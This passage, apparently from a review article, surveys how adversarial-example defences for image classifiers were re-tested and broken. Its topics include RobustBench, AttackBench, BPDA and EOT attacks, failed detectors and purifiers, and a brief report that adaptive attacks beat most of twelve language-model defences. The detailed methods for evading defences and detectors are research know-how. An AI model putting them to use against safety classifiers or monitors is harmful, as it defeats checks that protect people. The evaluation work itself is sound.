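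The re-test therefore reversed some rankings. Adversarial interpolation was about 23 points more robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues in the published figures, but almost eight points less robust when both were tested with the same attacks. Croce and Hein concluded that the most robust models were all variations or refinements of adversarial training. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

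### RobustBench

RobustBench turned the re-test into a permanent leaderboard. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, at the fixed budgets given earlier, so that differences between entries don't come from differences between attacks. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that satisfy three rules:

- The output must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the input.
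- The classifier must contain no randomness, so that the same input always gives the same output.
- The classifier must not run an optimisation loop to make a prediction.

The rules correspond closely to the three forms of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They also argue that each such defence needs a specially designed attack, and that nobody knows how to standardise these attacks. For random defences, the meaning of robust accuracy also changes, because the model may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

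The rules exclude randomness, which can improve robustness, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard. They plan to relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear. The rules also don't exclude masking that arises from training or from badly scaled logits. For example, the level-set network and k-winners-take-all are both on the leaderboard.

RobustBench therefore has two further safeguards. AutoAttack flags any of its own results that may be unreliable, and anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model. A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest found by AutoAttack or any other evaluation.

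In a copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard dated 2 April 2026, the top network at a budget of 8/255 was by Bartoldson and colleagues. Its robust accuracy was 73.71% in both the AutoAttack and best known columns, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%. The second entry scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but its best known score was 73.10%. The network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th of 99, with 44.04%. All of these models faced AutoAttack, so the rise from 44.04% to 73.71% reflects better models rather than weaker tests, although the leader also trained on 300 million synthetic images.

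*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, but criticises it for not showing how much accuracy on unaltered images robust models lose. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard does include one normally trained network, which scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The top-ranked model's accuracy on unaltered images is only about one point lower. *VanillaBench* compares robust models with ordinary ones more systematically and finds that the newest robust models are closer to ordinary models in accuracy than early ones were. The gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

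### The same attack in different software

A suite such as AutoAttack fixes the settings, but many researchers run attacks from general software libraries, whose versions may differ from the originals. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, from six libraries and from the attacks' designers, in more than 800 configurations. The targets were five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, so none could score better just by running longer.

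#### The optimality metric

AttackBench scores an attack by the whole curve of accuracy against budget, not by its result at one ε. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. These smallest changes define an imaginary best attack, the image-by-image rule applied to distances. If ρ is accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero, then

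optimality = (ρ × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ × ε₀ − area under the best attack's curve)

An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an area under its curve of ρ × ε₀, so it scores 0. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 1.

Suppose the smallest known changes for four correctly classified images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 0.09 and the area under the best curve is the average distance, 0.0425. An attack that finds changes of 0.02, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.09 has an area of 0.05, and its optimality is

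(0.09 − 0.05) / (0.09 − 0.0425) ≈ 0.84

An attack's overall score is its average over all the target networks. Even an attack with a score of 1 could be far from the optimum, since nobody knows the smallest changes that exist.

#### What the versions had in common, and what they did not

On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in the version from the ART library. ART started the attack from five random points by default, and the original from one. The extra starts used up the permitted passes before the attack could search at smaller budgets. The gap is partly due to the limit on passes, and the ART version might have done much better with unlimited computation.

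On ImageNet under L-infinity, the original version of APGD scored only 39.1%, while the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code used cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib used DLR loss. Two researchers who both report running APGD could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model.

They also found programming errors. One version of DeepFool could fail on a whole batch of images because of the label of a single image, and other attacks crashed under certain conditions. Many programs return the last image of the search, even when an earlier one was a better adversarial example. If the last image is poor, the evaluator will record a failed attack and a higher robust accuracy, with no crash to reveal the problem.

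None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, which supports APGD's automatic step-size rule. Targeted APGD ranked first under L-infinity on both datasets, scoring 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one sometimes missed smaller changes that others found.

The ranking might also look different outside image classification. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) split well-known attacks into interchangeable components, such as the loss, the random start and the rule for each step, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They compared each attack on seven datasets with a combined best attack much like the one in AttackBench, but their budgets also included computing time. The best attack depended heavily on the type of data, the threat model and whether the target had been adversarially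 trained. The benefit of a single component, such as a random start, also varied with the other components used.

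## What happened when proposed defences met attacks designed for them?

Researchers design an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works, whereas AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. Since 2016, several groups have re-tested published defences with adaptive attacks, and most of those defences lost much or all of their reported robustness.

### Defensive distillation

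Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed, trains two networks of the same size. A teacher network learns from ordinary labels. A distilled network then learns from the teacher's probabilities, which might rate a handwritten digit 80% likely to be a 7 and 20% likely to be a 1. During training, both networks divide their logits z by a constant T, called the temperature, before computing probabilities:

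pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

After training, the designers set T back to 1. They tested the defence with an attack that changes a small number of pixels. On MNIST, the attack's success rate was 91% against a network trained at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner found that the high temperature had stopped the attack from working but had not removed the adversarial examples. To give confident answers at T = 100, a network has to learn logits about 100 times as large as at T = 1. When they rebuilt the defence, the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. Once T is set back to 1, logits this large usually cause the saturation described in the previous section, and the gradient becomes 0.

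Carlini and Wagner's own attack uses the margin loss, so saturation didn't stop it. It succeeded on every image for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances. Distillation did force the attacker to make larger changes. For randomly chosen target labels, the average L2 change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But an attacker who accepts any error can choose the easiest wrong label, which lowered the average on CIFAR-10 to 0.36, less than the L2 budget of 0.5 that later became standard. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average change the attack needed.

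Carlini and Wagner also defeated defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples computed on an undefended MNIST network fooled the distilled one almost every time, provided that the undefended network misclassified them by a wide margin (κ = 40). FGSM still failed even when they restored the gradient by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T again, and they could not explain why.

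### Ten detectors

Because adversarial examples had proved so hard to classify correctly, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Three were neural networks, three used principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which data vary most), two used other statistical tests, and two blurred or randomised the input.

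Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the ten digits of MNIST and trained a network to assign adversarial examples to it. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell altered digits from natural ones. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both, the detectors caught nearly all examples from older attacks such as FGSM. They also caught 98.5% and 98%, respectively, of examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, as long as it targeted only the original classifier.

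An attacker who knows about the detector would attack the whole system. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on the eleven-class network of Grosse and colleagues and succeeded on every image. The average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

The separate detector required more work, because the attacker has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function with eleven logits. Ten are the classifier's own, and the eleventh is

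(D(x) + 1) × the largest of the classifier's ten logits

where D(x) is positive if the detector judges x to be adversarial and negative if it judges x to be natural. If the classifier's largest logit is 5 and D(x) is 0.4, the eleventh logit is 7, so "adversarial" wins. If D(x) is −0.4, the eleventh logit is 3 and the classifier's label wins. Any change that gives the combined function a chosen digit as its answer therefore gets past both networks. The attack again succeeded every time, with an average change of 2.31.

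They chose this function because its values stay on a similar scale throughout the search. If the scale varied too much, no single value of the attack's constant c would work well. They found that the most obvious loss often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than reported even against an attacker who did not know they existed. Against tailored attacks, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Detectors that worked on MNIST did much worse on CIFAR-10, where those of Grosse and Gong had to reject 40% of natural images to catch 70% of adversarial ones. The original tests showed that a network can learn to recognise the output of a particular attack, but they gave little reason to think that all adversarial examples share the same features.

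### How to attack through a defence that hides its gradients

Many defences apply a processing step g to the input before passing it to the classifier f, so the complete model is f(g(x)). When g involves rounding or a search, it can mask the gradients and make ordinary PGD fail.

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. The attacker runs the complete defence forwards, including g. When computing the gradient backwards through the layers, he replaces g with a smooth function that gives similar results. Many defences change a picture only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, and the smooth function can then simply return its input. This gives

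∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

Suppose g rounds every pixel to one of eight equally spaced levels, as in the earlier example of shattered gradients, so that 0.48 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. The true gradient is zero, but with BPDA the attacker computes the gradient for the rounded picture and applies it to the original pixel. If a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attacker increases 0.48 in small steps. Just above 0.50, the rounded value jumps to 4/7, or about 0.57, so raising the original pixel by little more than 0.02 changes the network's input by 0.14.

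The smooth replacement function must usually be used only in the backward pass. An attacker who also uses it in the forward pass is attacking a different model, and Athalye and colleagues found that this worked much less well or not at all. Because BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, the attack often needs more steps than one with exact gradients.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. Suppose the defence applies a random transformation t to each input. The attacker wants an altered image that raises the loss on average over all the choices the defence might make. Writing E for that average, he can use the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

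∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) × the sum over n random draws tᵢ of ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +1 on average but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3, following a bell curve. A single draw has the wrong sign about 37% of the time. Averaging 40 draws reduces the standard deviation to 3/√40, or about 0.47, and the average has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. The attacker has to do this averaging at every step. Repeating the whole attack from different starting points helps much less, because each run still follows unreliable gradients.

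### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques on defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models the designers had set.

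The table gives accuracy under attack for five of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, and for adversarial training, which did not. The perturbation budget is 0.031 in L-infinity, except for the input transformations and Defense-GAN, whose designers used L2.

| Defence | What it does | Data | Reported | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
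| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | The same | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Rebuild the picture, for example from patches of unaltered pictures | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a similar but more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
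| Defense-GAN | Replaces the digit with the closest one that a generative model can produce | MNIST | 70% or more | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Trains on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

The original evaluation of thermometer encoding used a white-box attack written specially for its rows of ones and zeros, but the attack was weak. The evaluation's own results suggested this, because adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues replaced the abrupt switch from zero to one with a gradual slope in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 30%.

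The designers of the random resizing and padding defence had tested it with attacks computed against a small, fixed set of sizes and positions. These attacks fitted that set too closely and often failed on other combinations. The defence has about 12,500 possible combinations, and the designers dismissed an attack on a larger share of them as "computationally impossible". EOT doesn't need to try them all, because it draws a few new combinations at each step. It reduced accuracy to zero even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

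Another random defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some of the values passed between layers. The original tests used an attack with a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

The PixelDefend paper considered an attack on the whole system but dismissed it, because the gradient through the defence's long search for a more probable image vanishes and takes a lot of computation. BPDA avoids computing that gradient.

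The remaining defence of the seven was a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input's distances to its neighbours are distributed. Its designers did not propose it as a defence, but argued that it was hard to evade because their adaptive attack had never succeeded. That attack had no limit on the size of its changes, so its complete failure suggested that its search was faulty. Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector without repairing that attack. They ignored the detector and generated adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of these as natural, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

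Defense-GAN partly withstood a BPDA attack, which succeeded 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues showed that the defence's generative model can itself produce adversarial digits, so a version that always found the closest digit would leave them unchanged and fail on every image. The actual defence searches imperfectly and changes some of these digits enough that they are classified correctly. Some of its measured robustness therefore comes from search errors, which are an unreliable basis for a security claim.

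### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did by 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them at least partially, using only known techniques. The designers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed that the new attacks worked. Designers were now running adaptive attacks, but the attacks were badly designed.

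#### k-winners-take-all

This defence is designed to destroy the network's gradients. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the outputs (0.9, 0.50, 0.49, 0.1) become (0.9, 0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.51, the result is (0.9, 0, 0.51, 0), and everything computed from it in later layers can change abruptly.

The defence's designers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 with ordinary training, and 50.0% with adversarial training. They used gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and transfer attacks from a separately trained copy of the network. They called transfer attacks the strongest black-box attacks, but had not tried attacks that query the defended model for scores or labels.

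Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD with 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by accident. They then plotted the loss near an image and found many small plateaus with sudden drops and rises between them. The gradient on one plateau gives that plateau's slope but no information about the next plateau.

An attacker can still use the overall trend of the loss across many plateaus. Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average slope of the loss around the current image from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the perturbation budget. Repeating this for 100 steps took about two million perturbed copies per image. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. AutoAttack, without this adjustment, had left a network of this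 type with 18.50% accuracy.

#### ME-Net

ME-Net removes random pixels from a picture, fills the gaps by assuming that the picture has a simple overall structure, and trains the classifier on the resulting pictures. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated similar defences with BPDA. ME-Net's designers used BPDA in their evaluation, treating the whole processing step as if it returned the picture unchanged. They also tried many random restarts, black-box attacks and two attacks of their own.

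Tramèr and colleagues repeated the BPDA attack and got results similar to the designers', with 35% accuracy for an ordinarily trained network and 50% for an adversarially trained one. Each gradient in this attack depended on a single random choice of missing pixels, so they combined BPDA with EOT, averaging the gradient over 40 random choices at every step. Accuracy fell to 15% for the ordinarily trained network and 32% for the adversarially trained one.

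The processing changed pictures more than BPDA assumes here, because the reconstruction barely filled the gaps. Even so, a version of the attack that accounted for the missing pixels more exactly did slightly worse. With the processing removed, attacks on the ordinarily trained classifier alone still could not push its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made the classifier itself a little more robust, but the random processing contributed much less than the original test suggested.

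#### Other errors in the designers' tests

Several of the thirteen defences had simpler problems. These four were all for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.01 for the diverse ensemble and about 8/255 for the other three.

| Defence | Problem with the original test | Reported | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse ensemble of networks | Ten small steps, too few for the attack to finish | 48.4% | 0% |
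| Error-correcting codes | Unnecessary logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable | 57% | Under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Averaged finished perturbations instead of averaging gradients at each step | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Classifier with adversarially trained detectors | The loss also rewarded fooling detectors that had no effect on the decision | 30% | 11% |

For the diverse ensemble, tripling the attack's step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating it three times lowered it to 7%. Another attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images. Mixup inference, which blends each picture with randomly chosen others, ended up with almost the same accuracy as the 42.5% its underlying network had without the defence.

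Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence in the last row to survive. It has one detector for each class and rejects a picture if the detector for the predicted class flags it. If the attacker makes the classifier predict "dog", only the dog detector matters. The loss that the designers used to attack their defence also rewarded high scores from the detectors for other wrong classes, which wasted part of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, first making the classifier predict that class and then getting the picture past that class's detector.

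Another detector relied on the same assumption as many of those from 2017, that adversarial examples look unusual to the network. It added noise to an input and rejected the input if the logits changed in a suspicious way. Minimum-change attacks tend to stop so close to the decision boundary that noise pushes the image back across it, while PGD tends to produce unusually confident errors. The detector could recognise either pattern. Tramèr and colleagues instead took a natural picture x_t from another class and searched for an altered image x′ with the same logits:

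minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

The model's answers were then neither unusually weak nor unusually confident. The detection rate fell from the 71.4% reported by the designers to 17% with this loss, and to 0% when Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise with EOT. The designers had used EOT alone, which was not enough because their loss still rewarded overconfident errors.

### Defences that adapt to each input

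Some defences run an optimisation for each new input before giving an answer, for example to remove a suspected perturbation. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine of them on image classification and compared each with a static defence, which uses the same fixed network for every input. None of the nine did significantly better than the static defence, and some made the underlying network less robust while requiring more computation for each answer.

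The comparison with the underlying network matters because that network may already be adversarially trained. The complete system could then score 45% under attack even if its test-time step added no robustness. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising and recommend specific ways to test it.

Re-tests of defences for language models have had similar results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve recent defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

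### Why adversarial training held up

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. AutoAttack later lowered that accuracy by at most three percentage points. Many of the failed defences are more complicated, which often made them harder to test but not more robust.

Most of the failed defences add a component to a network, such as an encoding, a random step or a detector. The classifier behind it may be as easy to fool as before, so the protection lasts only until an attacker finds a way to compute a useful gradient past the component. Adversarial training instead changes the classifier's own weights, which leaves an ordinary network with gradients that an attacker can use. The ME-Net result fits this explanation, since part of the robustness that remained was in the trained classifier.

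The original evaluation was also much stronger. Mądry and colleagues both trained and tested with PGD, a strong attack for this kind of network, and according to Athalye and colleagues, they checked for all the usual signs of gradient masking. They also claimed only 46% accuracy under attack, compared with the 80% claimed for thermometer encoding with adversarial training.

Re-testing can confirm a claim about a model that is not very robust. Cascade adversarial training, the other ICLR 2018 defence whose claims were confirmed, uses an earlier network to compute some of its training examples. Its designers had used a strong attack and reported only about 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. The method of Mądry and colleagues scores more than 70% at that budget.

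Adversarial training also depends on the attack that generates its training examples. If a defence hides its gradients, the attack used in training may miss most adversarial examples, so the network never learns to resist them. Combining such a defence with adversarial training can therefore give a less robust network than adversarial training alone. Accuracy under attack was 30% with thermometer encoding, compared with 47% without it, and 32% with ME-Net, compared with more than 40% for the same type of network without it. Adding k-winners-take-all left almost no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues therefore recommend using a strong adaptive attack during training as well as in the final test.

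The evidence supports adversarial training only against the kind of change used in training, since networks trained for L-infinity can fail badly under other norms. The evidence is also that attacks have failed, not a proof that none can succeed, although adversarial training has faced more attacks, from more research groups, than most other defences.

### Which defences get re-tested?

Researchers have a reason to re-test defences they suspect will fail, because a successful attack makes a better paper than an unsuccessful one. The failure rate can therefore be much higher among re-tested defences than among all defences.

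The main studies reduced this bias to different degrees. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues took every paper at one conference that met their criteria, so neither group picked defences because they looked weak. Seven failures out of nine is good evidence about that conference in 2018, but nine papers is a small sample. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, and say they did not drop any after seeing the results. When they thought two would fail in the same situations, they included only one.

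Choosing defences for variety can also raise the failure rate. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of whether language models can break published defences, that dozens of variants of adversarial training hardly differ for an attacker. A study that seeks variety will include few of these variants, although their robustness is the most likely to be real. Croce and Hein's broader re-test with AutoAttack included many of them, and only 13 of its 49 models without random components lost more than ten percentage points.

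No one knows the failure rate for all published defences. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. They also searched almost all papers posted to a large preprint site over ten years and found 211 with clearly distinct defences and public code. The ratio of thirty to 211, about 14%, is not a failure rate, because the two counts come from different collections of papers and the ratio would treat every untested defence as a success.

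Many of the other defences may never be tested independently. Carlini and colleagues could run the code from only 46 of the 211 papers, often because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. They also report that researchers rarely consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so some attacks, successful or not, probably go unrecorded.

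## Is passing a standard attack suite enough?

AutoAttack works best on a model that always gives the same answer for the same image, has useful gradients, and makes an error whenever its highest-scoring output is not the correct label. Some recent defences lack one or more of these properties. AutoAttack has overstated the robust accuracy of three kinds of these defences by ten percentage points or more, and in one case by about 50.

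### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove random noise from images. Image generators use such models to turn pure noise into a picture, but a defence can also use one to clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022. It first mixes the image x with random noise:

noisy image = √a × x + √(1 − a) × noise

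where a is a number between 0 and 1. It then removes the noise in many small steps. If a is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise in a typical pixel is about five times as large as the largest change allowed by a budget of 8/255. The added noise should drown out the attacker's perturbation, and the diffusion model should then restore a natural picture without it. With too little noise, the perturbation survives. With too much, the details that identify the object disappear. The method needs no adversarial training and works with an existing classifier.

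#### Why the usual attacks struggle

To compute a gradient through the purifier, the attacker has to store intermediate results from every denoising step, which often takes more memory than is available. Some designers therefore tested their purifiers with BPDA, which does not need this gradient. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving another equation to recover the gradient. The recovered gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

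The purifier also draws new noise each time it runs, so the same image can produce a different loss and even a different label. *ADBM* (2024) suggests that this randomness may disturb AutoAttack's step-size rule, which halves the step size when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss. Suppose every step raises the average loss by 0.1, but single measurements vary around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only about 56% of steps will then appear to raise the loss, so the attack will tend to shorten its steps even though every step raised the average loss. If it averaged each loss over 20 runs, the share would rise to 74%, still just below the threshold, and with 128 runs it would reach 95%.

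#### What better gradients found

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) attacked a shortened version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Its gradients fit in memory but only approximate those of the full purifier. The paper used them in PGD with 200 steps, averaging each gradient over 20 random runs (the EOT method described earlier). The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for three purifiers.

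| Purifier | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 59.53% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | Not given | 24.06% |

The quality of the gradient mattered even more than the choice of attack. DiffPure's accuracy against PGD with averaging was 74.38% when the gradients came from the adjoint method, nearly 28 points higher than when they came from the shortened purifier. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, results from AutoAttack and PGD differed by only about two points on DiffPure and six on ADP.

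*ADBM* also found PGD stronger than AutoAttack when both used full gradients and 20 random runs per step. The choice of attack can therefore favour one type of defence. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), adversarial training looked better under PGD with averaging, while purification looked better under AutoAttack. A fair comparison uses each defence's lower score across the two attacks.

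*DiffAttack* (2023) likewise concluded that AutoAttack fails on diffusion purification, and proposed a special loss for attacking it. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attributed more of the failure to faulty gradients. They found errors in all the earlier programs for computing exact gradients through a purifier. For example, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Some purifiers also compare the image with the original input during purification, and the programs ignored this comparison's contribution to the gradient.

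After correcting these faults and averaging over up to 128 runs, Kassis and colleagues found that AutoAttack did much better than earlier attacks designed for purification. Changes meant to improve those attacks, including DiffAttack's, weakened them. These results suggest that AutoAttack's algorithms can be adequate if the evaluator first supplies accurate gradients and averages over enough runs. They don't necessarily contradict *ADBM*, which compared AutoAttack with PGD using fewer runs.

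Kassis and colleagues also explain why purification protects less than its designers expected. The purifier is itself a neural network, so an attack that follows gradients through the whole system can steer it towards a picture that the classifier gets wrong. The designers had assumed that the purifier always returns a natural picture of the original object.

#### One purification or many?

Most earlier tests purified the finished adversarial example once and recorded the answer. Suppose an altered image has a 10% chance of causing an error each time the purifier runs. A single test will usually count it as a failed attack, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of causing at least one error. Kassis and colleagues therefore also used a stricter measure, which counts an image as robust only if it is labeled correctly after each of several purifications. By this measure,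 robustness fell below 17.19%.

This figure isn't directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.84%, because it assumes that the attacker can try again. That is realistic for spam but less so for a system that blocks a user after a few failures. A strict count also includes errors caused by the purifier's own randomness. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimated worst-case robustness at 14.1% for a weak purifier with nine denoising steps, and points out that such purifiers can also misclassify images that they would otherwise get right. Its successful attack ran on two A100 data-centre processors for two days.

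A defender can reduce the randomness by purifying several copies of an image and taking the most common label. Kassis and colleagues found that this majority vote kept some robustness against norm-limited attacks, but they reduced robustness to about 0% with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels. These changes do not keep to the usual norm limits, so the result does not refute a claim of robustness at 8/255.

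Newer purifiers create a similar difficulty. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, study purifiers that repeatedly adjust the picture by running their own optimisation. They report that an evaluation can greatly overestimate robustness if the attack doesn't compute gradients correctly through that optimisation, including how the purifier's own gradients change with the input.

### Classifiers with dummy classes

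Dummy-class defences have usable gradients, but AutoAttack directs its search at the wrong goal. In 2024, Yanyun Wang and colleagues proposed a version that adds K outputs to a classifier with K labels, giving each real label a dummy partner. During training, the network learns to label an unaltered cat picture "cat" and an adversarial one "dummy cat". In use, the defence reports "cat" for both. This relaxes the requirement that the network treat unaltered and adversarial pictures alike, and the designers hoped it would improve robustness without the usual loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

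For a picture of a cat, suppose the network's logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dummy cat and 2 for dog. AutoAttack tries to make some other output exceed "cat". The easiest to raise is often "dummy cat", because training has taught the network to move altered cats there. If the logits become 3, 6 and 2.5, the attack has achieved its own goal, but the defence still answers "cat". To cause a real error, the attacker has to satisfy a different condition:

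max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < the largest logit of all other outputs

where z_y is the logit of the correct label and z_{y+K} that of its dummy partner.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack for this condition. It maximises

w × loss for the correct label + (1 − w) × loss for its dummy partner

with the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_{y+K})))

The constant c controls how sharply the attack switches between the two outputs. With c = 2, close to the best value in one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a lead of 1 for "cat" over "dummy cat" gives "cat" a weight of 0.88. If the dummy leads by 1, the weights swap. The attack therefore mainly pushes down whichever output is keeping the answer correct, but still pushes down the other somewhat. With a very large c, it would push down only one output at a time, which they found worked less well. They also divide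 the logits by the gap between the two highest, which prevents the saturation that can ruin cross-entropy gradients.

The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for three dummy-class networks, each based on a different form of adversarial training. The longer version of the new attack also tries each wrong label in turn.

| Data and training method | AutoAttack (4,900 steps) | DAWA (100 steps) | Longer DAWA (1,000 steps) |
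|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

On the network in the first row, DAWA surpassed AutoAttack's final result after three steps, so a lack of computation explains little of AutoAttack's failure.

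The corrected scores also change how the defence compares with ordinary adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, so the first network looked far more robust at its original score of 58.61% but looks less robust at its corrected score of 29.52%. The networks differ in design, so the comparison isn't precise, but the dummy classes may have gained their high ordinary accuracy (88.81%) by giving up some robustness.

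### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes copies of the input at several resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and passes the copies together through one network. Small classifiers attached to different layers of the network each score every label, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores.

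CrossMax is meant to prevent an attack on a few layers from determining the answer. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all the scores in that layer, then subtracts each label's highest score across the layers from all of that label's scores. Each label's final score is the third-highest of its resulting values. If an attack greatly raises the score for "dog" in only one or two layers, the third-highest value for "dog" may hardly change.

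Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They had tested the defence with AutoAttack, and it also behaved as robust networks often do. When they changed a blank picture so that the model classified it as a cat, cat-like features appeared.

#### The first attack and its error

In November 2024, Jie Zhang and three colleagues published an attack that, according to Fort, reduced the defence's robust accuracy to near zero. While trying to reproduce this result, Fort found that the attack exceeded its budget. The program ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. It limited changes to 8/255 in each round, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original picture.

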